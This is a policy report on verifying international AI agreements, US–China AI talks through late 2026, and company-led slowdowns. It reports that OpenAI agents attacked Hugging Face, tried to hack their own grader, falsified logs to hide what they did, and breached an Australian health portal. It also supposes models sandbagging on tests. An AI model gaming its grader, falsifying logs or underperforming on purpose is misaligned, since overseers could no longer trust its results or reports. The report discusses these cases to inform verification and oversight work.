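The scheme that Baker and colleagues propose begins with declarations. Owners of large numbers of AI chips would report where the chips were and what they had done. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. It followed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There were no large hidden data centres.

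A side that wanted to cheat could choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk of being caught. Spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would achieve almost nothing.

The second task depends on good tests, and the attack on Hugging Face gave a reason to doubt them because OpenAI's agents also tried to hack their own grader. If a model interfered with its result, inspectors could confirm that the developer ran the test as agreed and still get the wrong answer. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that defines AI verification to include proof of proper safety testing. Such proof would be useful, but the test itself could still be unreliable.

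### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. Three are technical and three rely on people. Tracking chips supports the technical layers by making it harder to assemble a hidden data centre. The development times in this table are from Harack and colleagues:

| Method | What it could detect | Readiness in 2025 | Time to develop |
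|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Mostly familiar methods, but older chips are hard to trace | No separate estimate |
| Security features in chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Available on some chips, but probably hackable | Several years for new features |
| Devices that monitor network traffic | Data exchanges that do not fit the declared work | Designs exist, with unsolved problems | Perhaps several months |
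| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work in known data centres | Analysis methods are incomplete | Perhaps several months |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Nearly ready | Comparatively short |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Nearly ready | Comparatively short |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use | None |

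Inspectors would track chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. If 1% of registered chips were missing, and owners had to produce any chip on request, a random check of just 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and sampling registered chips can't reveal unregistered ones, such as those that were smuggled or made in a secret factory.

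Chips could also keep a record of their own work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's. Together, they could produce a signed record of the code and data behind each model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some existing versions of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

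The two reports disagree about how far to trust these features today. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout because leading chips already have confidential computing. Baker and colleagues think governments could probably defeat the current versions, noting that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The more cautious view is safer for an agreement between the United States and China, because the government with the strongest reason to break the security would also hold the chips.

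Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, since each side can examine a simple sensor more easily than an advanced chip. Power meters could show that a data centre was using more electricity than its declared tasks required. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a training run on computers they trusted, to see whether they got roughly the same result. These methods work best on large violations, because a small project can fall within the margin of error.

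The estimate of several months for such devices may be right for simple ones but looks optimistic for a complete system. Baker and colleagues say that monitoring all traffic between chips would require companies to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware, and that precise checks might require a device for every chip, so millions in total. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after up to five years of serious effort.

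Little of that effort had begun when the two reports appeared in July 2025. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading type of monitoring device, less than the price of 140 H100s. They expected a further $2–10 million for this and related technology in 2025. If governments started in earnest in 2027 and needed five years, the system would be ready in 2032. By then, at the slower rate in the table of H100s, fewer than 400 chips could reproduce what takes 32,000 today.

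Borrowing methods from nuclear inspection could save some time in developing AI verification. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods might guide this work. Some seem easy to adapt, such as using cameras that show signs of tampering and checking buildings during construction to confirm that the plans are accurate and there are no hidden rooms.

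### People who might talk

Checks that rely on personnel can start sooner. Technical papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a secret team of 20, the chance would be 18%.

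Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, financial rewards for whistleblowers, and anonymous reporting. Staff could also accidentally reveal a violation in interviews. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but the researchers do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Whistleblowing will probably work less well in countries that severely punish people for revealing state secrets.

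Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But they can miss a lot. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the Gulf War, and concealed parts of it for years afterwards, along with most of its biological weapons programme. Those parts of both programmes came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute.

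Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre would together have an 87.5% chance. A side that cheated might also have to involve more people to defeat a technical check, which would create more potential whistleblowers.

### Testing secrets without reading them

Harack and colleagues propose a way to weaken the trade-off between transparency and security for AI. The owner's data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short code that commits the owner to the data's contents without revealing them. The two sides would also jointly build and guard a second data centre in a neutral country.

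The owner would later take the data there in encrypted form. The codes would prove that it was the original data, and the inspectors' tests would run on it without either side seeing the other's secrets. Only the result would leave the building, and the computers would then erase everything else. This would be close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspections reveal only whether a side has complied.

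In July 2025 Harack and colleagues knew of no system that did all of this. A computer could check only rules that could be written as software. The system would also struggle with AI that uses the internet, because information could enter and leave during the work. Human experts could exercise more judgement, but their memories can't be erased. The researchers suggest that the experts might step in only when an automatic test finds something wrong.

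Cruder limits might avoid these problems. A treaty could restrict how many chips an owner connects, which would make large models harder to train. Inspectors could check the wiring without learning much about the work. Harack and colleagues cite *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher 2024), which explores how such arrangements could make forbidden work about a hundred times as expensive. But the same limits would also slow many harmless uses.

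### The speed of self-improvement

The speed of recursive self-improvement would be the hardest thing to check, because nobody can see it from outside a data centre. An American regulator would face the same problem if it had to enforce speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which Amodei included among his principles for AI legislation in November 2026.

Even inspectors inside the building might struggle to verify compliance. An AI system that writes code for a company's app may also write code for the company's next model. Researchers can run many experiments that are each too small to cross a compute threshold, and the most valuable result may be an idea that fits on one page. A company could also use its best model only for its own research, so the public would see no sign of the progress until much later.

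One option is to limit the compute that developers use for AI research. The technical checks could help inspectors estimate how much they used, if developers declared all their work and labelled it honestly. But such a limit would control the compute used more than the progress made. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, the same amount of compute can run three times as many equally capable AI researchers after one year and nine times as many after two. The limit would have to fall steadily to keep the amount of AI research constant.

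Inspectors could instead test each developer's best internal model at regular intervals to see how quickly it was improving. That would measure progress directly, but only after it had happened. If AI made research ten times faster and tests were three months apart, developers could make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, between tests. The tests would be useless if a developer hid its best model or the model deliberately performed badly.

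People inside the company could notice things that neither method measures, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. Self-improvement could weaken this safeguard, though, because AI would replace many of the engineers who might otherwise report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might require developers to train the AI systems that replace engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But that would rely on those systems behaving as intended, and people who fear a loss of control doubt that they would.

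Compute limits, frequent tests and evaluators would together probably catch a developer that automated nearly all its research in declared data centres, but they would be much less likely to catch one that went moderately faster than the agreement allowed. The 1963 test ban left out the explosions that were hardest to detect. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs but not the speed of research, though it would then leave out the activity that most worries Amodei.

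### How sure would a government need to be?

No arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, according to Harack and colleagues. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. A government that expected superintelligence to determine who dominates the world would demand much better evidence of compliance.

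In the two-state game, the more harm a state would suffer from losing the race, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back. When the prize was 10, the harm from a catastrophe (C) was 100 and the harm from losing was 5, a state needed to be only 38% sure. If the harm from losing rises to 100, because the winner could control the loser permanently, a state gets −110 if it alone holds back and −60 if both race. Being deceived therefore leaves it 50 worse off than if both had raced, and it must be about 93% sure of its rival before it can hold back without inspections.

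Now suppose that inspections have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to rejoin the race on equal terms. If the chance that the rival will cheat is *q*, holding back is better when

4(1 − *q*) ≥ 50*q*(1 − *d*).

The left side is the expected benefit of restraint if the rival is honest, and the right side is the expected loss from missing a breach. If the rival has a 10% chance of cheating, inspections need to catch it early enough in at least 28% of cases. That minimum rises to 81% if the chance of cheating is 30%, and to 92% if it is 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that moderately good inspections could support an agreement between states that already have some trust in each other, while deeply suspicious states would need very good ones. Good inspections would also reduce *q* by making cheating less attractive.

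Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. The hidden run on 20,000 chips would take about 145 days, so even inspectors who were certain to find it on day 200 would be too late to stop it. A short delay in finding it might be harmless if the model still needed months of further work, but disastrous if the model could start improving itself immediately.

A government can also reduce the damage from being deceived by keeping its researchers together and its chips in working order, so that it could restart work quickly if its rival cheated. That would make imperfect inspections safer to accept, although the rival might see the preparations as a sign that the government planned to cheat.

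## How far have governments got, and what holds them back?

Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits and created two UN bodies, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a communication line for AI accidents. None of these steps limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Most of the texts commit governments only to talk, and the United States and China describe some of their agreements differently.

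### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. They accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and that the risks cross borders. They promised to study those risks together, adopt policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again, none of which required them to change their laws.

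Later summits did not build steadily on that start:

| Summit | United States | China | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared study of the risks and further meetings |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
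| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation on the uses and safety of AI |

The Seoul statement came closest to a common standard. Ministers wanted to work out when a model's risks would be too severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. But that summit focused on investment and access, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests it thought the text required little.

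Governments have also written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but exempts national security and sets no limit on how capable AI systems can be. It therefore has more legal force than the summit declarations but does little to address the risk of losing control of AI.

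### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. All governments can discuss AI at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI.

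The panel could help governments agree on where the danger begins, but it cannot make a company show it an unreleased model. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, which opposed the panel's 40 members when the Assembly voted on their appointment in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 countries, including China, voted in favour.

### Geneva and Peru (2024)

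The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

Six months later, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They did not define human control or provide for any checks. Checks would have been very difficult because they would involve some of the most secret computers either country owns.

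The pledge also does not stop AI from influencing a nuclear decision. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president had a few minutes to respond, a human would still give the order. So the pledge does not cover the more likely ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war.

### The dialogue and the incident channel (September 2026)

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University said the visit had helped to make discussion of the subject more pragmatic. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the two countries' first AI dialogue since Trump returned to office. Their negotiators then discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

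After the visit each government published its own list of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), most of which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. The Chinese one is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI comes seventh, just ahead of two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. On AI they compare as follows:

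| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

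The two governments therefore agree on the substance, and the difference over the name is probably harmless while they are only talking. It would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot in the Trump administration's sense, or no existing system in the researchers' sense.

Neither text gives a date for opening the channel or requires a government to use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to report.

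Older agreements were more precise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. An AI incident is harder to define because small ones are common and serious ones may look ordinary at first. Experts interviewed by Voice of America differed on what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should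 reach both leaders quickly.

A low threshold would produce so many warnings that officials might start to ignore them, while a high one would delay warnings until harm had been done and exclude the near misses that are most useful for learning how control fails. Triolo also pointed out that each government must first make its own companies report incidents. A government can't warn others about incidents it doesn't know about, and AI agents may try to conceal them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did by falsifying logs.

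### Would a warning be believed?

A hotline between the US and China might not calm a crisis, even if it were used promptly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

For example, suppose an American company's agent shuts down a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington calls to say that it was an accident, Beijing learns nothing, because an attacker would say the same. But suppose Washington also hands over convincing logs of what the agent did. If it could produce such logs after 90% of real accidents but fake them after only 10% of attacks, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 3%.

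The numbers are invented, but they show why the channel would need evidence and people able to judge it. That evidence could be sensitive, since logs might reveal how the model works or what else it was doing. The same trade-off between sharing evidence and protecting sensitive information makes inspections difficult on a larger scale. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

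Another risk is that nobody answers the hotline. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States sees a hotline mainly as a safety device, but China has also treated contact as something it can withdraw in protest. Both governments apparently see room for improvement, since the September results included a plan for their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

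### Shenzhen (November 2026)

Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described wider aims for the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the direct line for serious incidents. Sharing test methods would be a step towards common standards, although each country could still release any model it liked.

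Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

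The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua, the state news agency, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That statement does not mention weapons or military decisions. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) noted on the day of the meeting that the White House had not yet published its own statement.

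The main evidence for the military understanding is therefore what one American official said on television. The understanding may still be real, because leaders often agree privately and Xi's words are compatible with it. But both governments reported the pledge in Peru, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He said once that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and later that AI should not be autonomous in "major" actions. The second version might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small operation. Even under the first, a person who approves a hundred targets in a minute would count as "involved". Neither country would have to give up much under the looser reading, and the Pentagon's plans had not suggested restraint. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous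 Warfare Command on 30 September, and that two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in war had not passed.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Officials had expected to hold it around the APEC summit, but accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe only a conversation between the two presidents and don't mention a separate session on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is a weaker commitment than their September promise to establish it. Before the meeting, an investor told the AFP news agency that one of the real questions was "who sits at each end", and the meeting produced no public answer.

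### Distrust

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American offers of limits on AI as a trap, and this suspicion helps explain the failure in Geneva. If China is behind, an equal limit on both countries would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials have little reason to believe the United States would propose one for any other purpose.

The talks of 2026 met the same suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a Shanghai conference in July. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the talks.

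They were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid spying allegations involving a Chinese national.

The meeting went ahead, and Beijing's account of it did not mention the chip controls. This suggests that the controls need not prevent cooperation on accidents, since either country can want a warning without trusting the other's intentions. Bessent also kept the two subjects apart, saying that the United States had to stay ahead and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

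Keeping them apart would be much harder in an agreement that limited AI development, because most proposals would rely on counting chips. China would have to declare how many it had and where they were, including any obtained in breach of American rules. Washington could then use the list to find the smugglers and close the remaining gaps in its controls. As long as the controls stay in force, honest declarations would leave China with fewer chips, so it has a reason to hide them even if it would otherwise accept a limit. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder for foreigners to count. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own.

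### Two ideas of who should decide

At the APEC summit, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). But soon afterwards, Frudd reports, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

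The two statements are easier to reconcile if he mainly objects to international bodies that could constrain the United States. A deal between two presidents leaves each free to interpret it, or to abandon it without asking anyone. A permanent institution with inspectors would take away some of that freedom, which is why it would reassure a rival.

The US has applied the same policy to the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2026. A White House official said the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The US has also cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks, with AI innovation among the main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The G20 leaders meet at Trump's Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The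 G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so the summit had produced nothing by the beginning of the month. Since the G20 normally works by consensus and the host shapes its agenda, a new body for AI is very unlikely, though Trump and Xi, who expect to meet there, could still announce something of their own.

Beijing takes almost the opposite position on institutions. It has long called for the UN to lead AI governance, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. But it rejected the American companies' appeals for a slowdown. Many developing countries support China at the UN, the General Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and the new UN bodies do not cover military AI. Beijing can therefore support UN governance without giving up much, while a slowdown might leave it permanently behind.

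The US and China disagree about where to negotiate as well as what to agree on. The US will discuss AI with China one-on-one but rejects a global institution. China wants a global institution but has not offered to let one limit its own most advanced work. Each can blame the other for the lack of progress, and neither has had to say what limits it would accept.

### The countries without a seat

In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. Under the September arrangement, the US government would have no duty to tell Australia about such an incident, because the channel connects only the United States and China. Australia's leader was among the 22 who asked that month for mandatory testing of frontier models, but none of them can compel an American or Chinese company to test a model it doesn't release in their markets.

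When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet authorities said nothing in public until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Within five months, countries had negotiated a convention that requires a government to warn, directly or through the IAEA, any state that a nuclear accident may physically affect. The United States and China both belong to it. A similar convention for AI would be harder to write because nobody can forecast an AI agent's path the way they can forecast the wind. But it would protect the likely victims without requiring anyone to slow down, so it might avoid some of Trump's objections to global regulation.

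Some smaller powers have a modest role. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test models. The countries included Australia, Kenya and Singapore, along with Britain and the United States. The members can compare methods and test models together, but China was not among them and the network has no power to block a model's release.

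### A limit or a first step?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, reported by VOA, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. Chan likewise told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He added that Trump had more room to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead, so even talks might become harder if China caught up.

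Others see the summit as a beginning. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said it had produced no major breakthrough but had set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Such talks could help create the common knowledge that an assurance game requires, but only if both sides said what they really believed.

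The two views are compatible for now. McGuire also thinks dialogue can build confidence, and nobody on the hopeful side predicted an early treaty. The two sides disagree about whether modest cooperation changes what the two governments will later accept. The history since 2023 supports McGuire more, because the Bletchley Declaration did not lead to common thresholds and the Geneva talks were not followed by a second round for two years. But the sceptics' case relies on relations staying much as they are, and the shocks of 2026 have already revived talks that Washington had dropped.

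By early December 2026 the United States and China had reached only the weakest form of coordination, an agreement to exchange information, and it was not clear that they had begun to carry it out. They had also made two narrow promises about military decisions that no one can verify. Sharing test methods, as Bessent hopes to do, might eventually lead to common standards, but there is no agreed test that a model must pass, and no sign that the two governments have negotiated over pacing or halting AI development.

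Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that a key measure of success was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The two presidents have managed that for trade. The Board of Trade they chartered in May held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was already planning another on agriculture.

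## Can companies slow down together without a treaty?

AI companies could agree on a slowdown much faster than governments. Only a few of them train frontier models, and none needs a parliament to ratify its decisions. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon backed him, and Alberto reports that Altman also committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators. The United States and China took from the spring to September just to agree on a line for reporting accidents.

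Companies that want to slow down together without a treaty face three obstacles. A company that slows down may lose customers and investors to one that does not. American antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down. And any company that does not join the agreement can use the time to catch up.

### From a pledge to a delay

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By June it was making a conditional offer instead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. In terms of the two-state game, it no longer promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals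 did, and now presented itself as a player in an assurance game.

Felstead notes that a public appeal for a joint pause had already failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months, and none did, although tens of thousands of people signed the appeal.

The next appeal, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, came from the companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of his co-founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. But the signatories wanted only the option to slow down, so a company could support them without slowing down.

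OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, doesn't give the cost or length of the September pause.

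Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause by a company that has just lost control of its agents, which has its own reasons to stop because a second attack could ruin it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

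### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

In his September plan, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. A model that reached a certain capability would have to meet certain safety conditions before anyone developed it further or released it. NDTV Profit reports that he also suggested limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI.

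AI companies that would each prefer to slow down could agree to do so together, but American law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including bare agreements to limit output. A pact to stop developing and releasing AI models looks very much like an agreement of this kind.

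Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to test this through years of litigation that could end in triple damages.

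The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other developers. They then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small because nobody has agreed to anything. If the developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is much higher. They could also each hire the same auditor to run the tests and order the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

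The terms that would make a pact effective, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

Talking about safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but this does not settle whether they could coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had been doing for several weeks. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, though on its own that would not protect an agreement on pace. Koenig (2026), in *Trump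 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab that had a concern.

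Official guidance would help, but aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Even favourable guidelines would only show what federal officials intended to do, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A firm agreement on pace would therefore need an exemption from Congress, or a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, though he sees no sign of one coming soon. Unlike an exemption, it would also bind American companies that refused to join a voluntary pact.

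### What an embedded evaluator could establish

Companies that agreed to slow down would need to know whether their rivals had actually slowed down. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the details of model architecture. Under the terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction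 was justified.

Those terms resulted from some bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators at Anthropic still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

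With this kind of access, evaluators could check whether a training run had begun, whether a new model was already helping to build its successor, or whether the company had kept quiet about an accident. They could not order anyone to stop, and a team inside Anthropic would learn very little about Google. An agreement among companies would need a team in each one, and each team would have to publish enough to convince rivals that the company was complying.

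In a project separate from its embedded team, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. Its November report estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown. Amodei published his September essay while METR was still at work, so the finding is little evidence of what Anthropic did afterwards. Outsiders could not have measured the speed-up without such access, and they cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted a lot. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this was a drawback but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

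Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks have teams of resident examiners.

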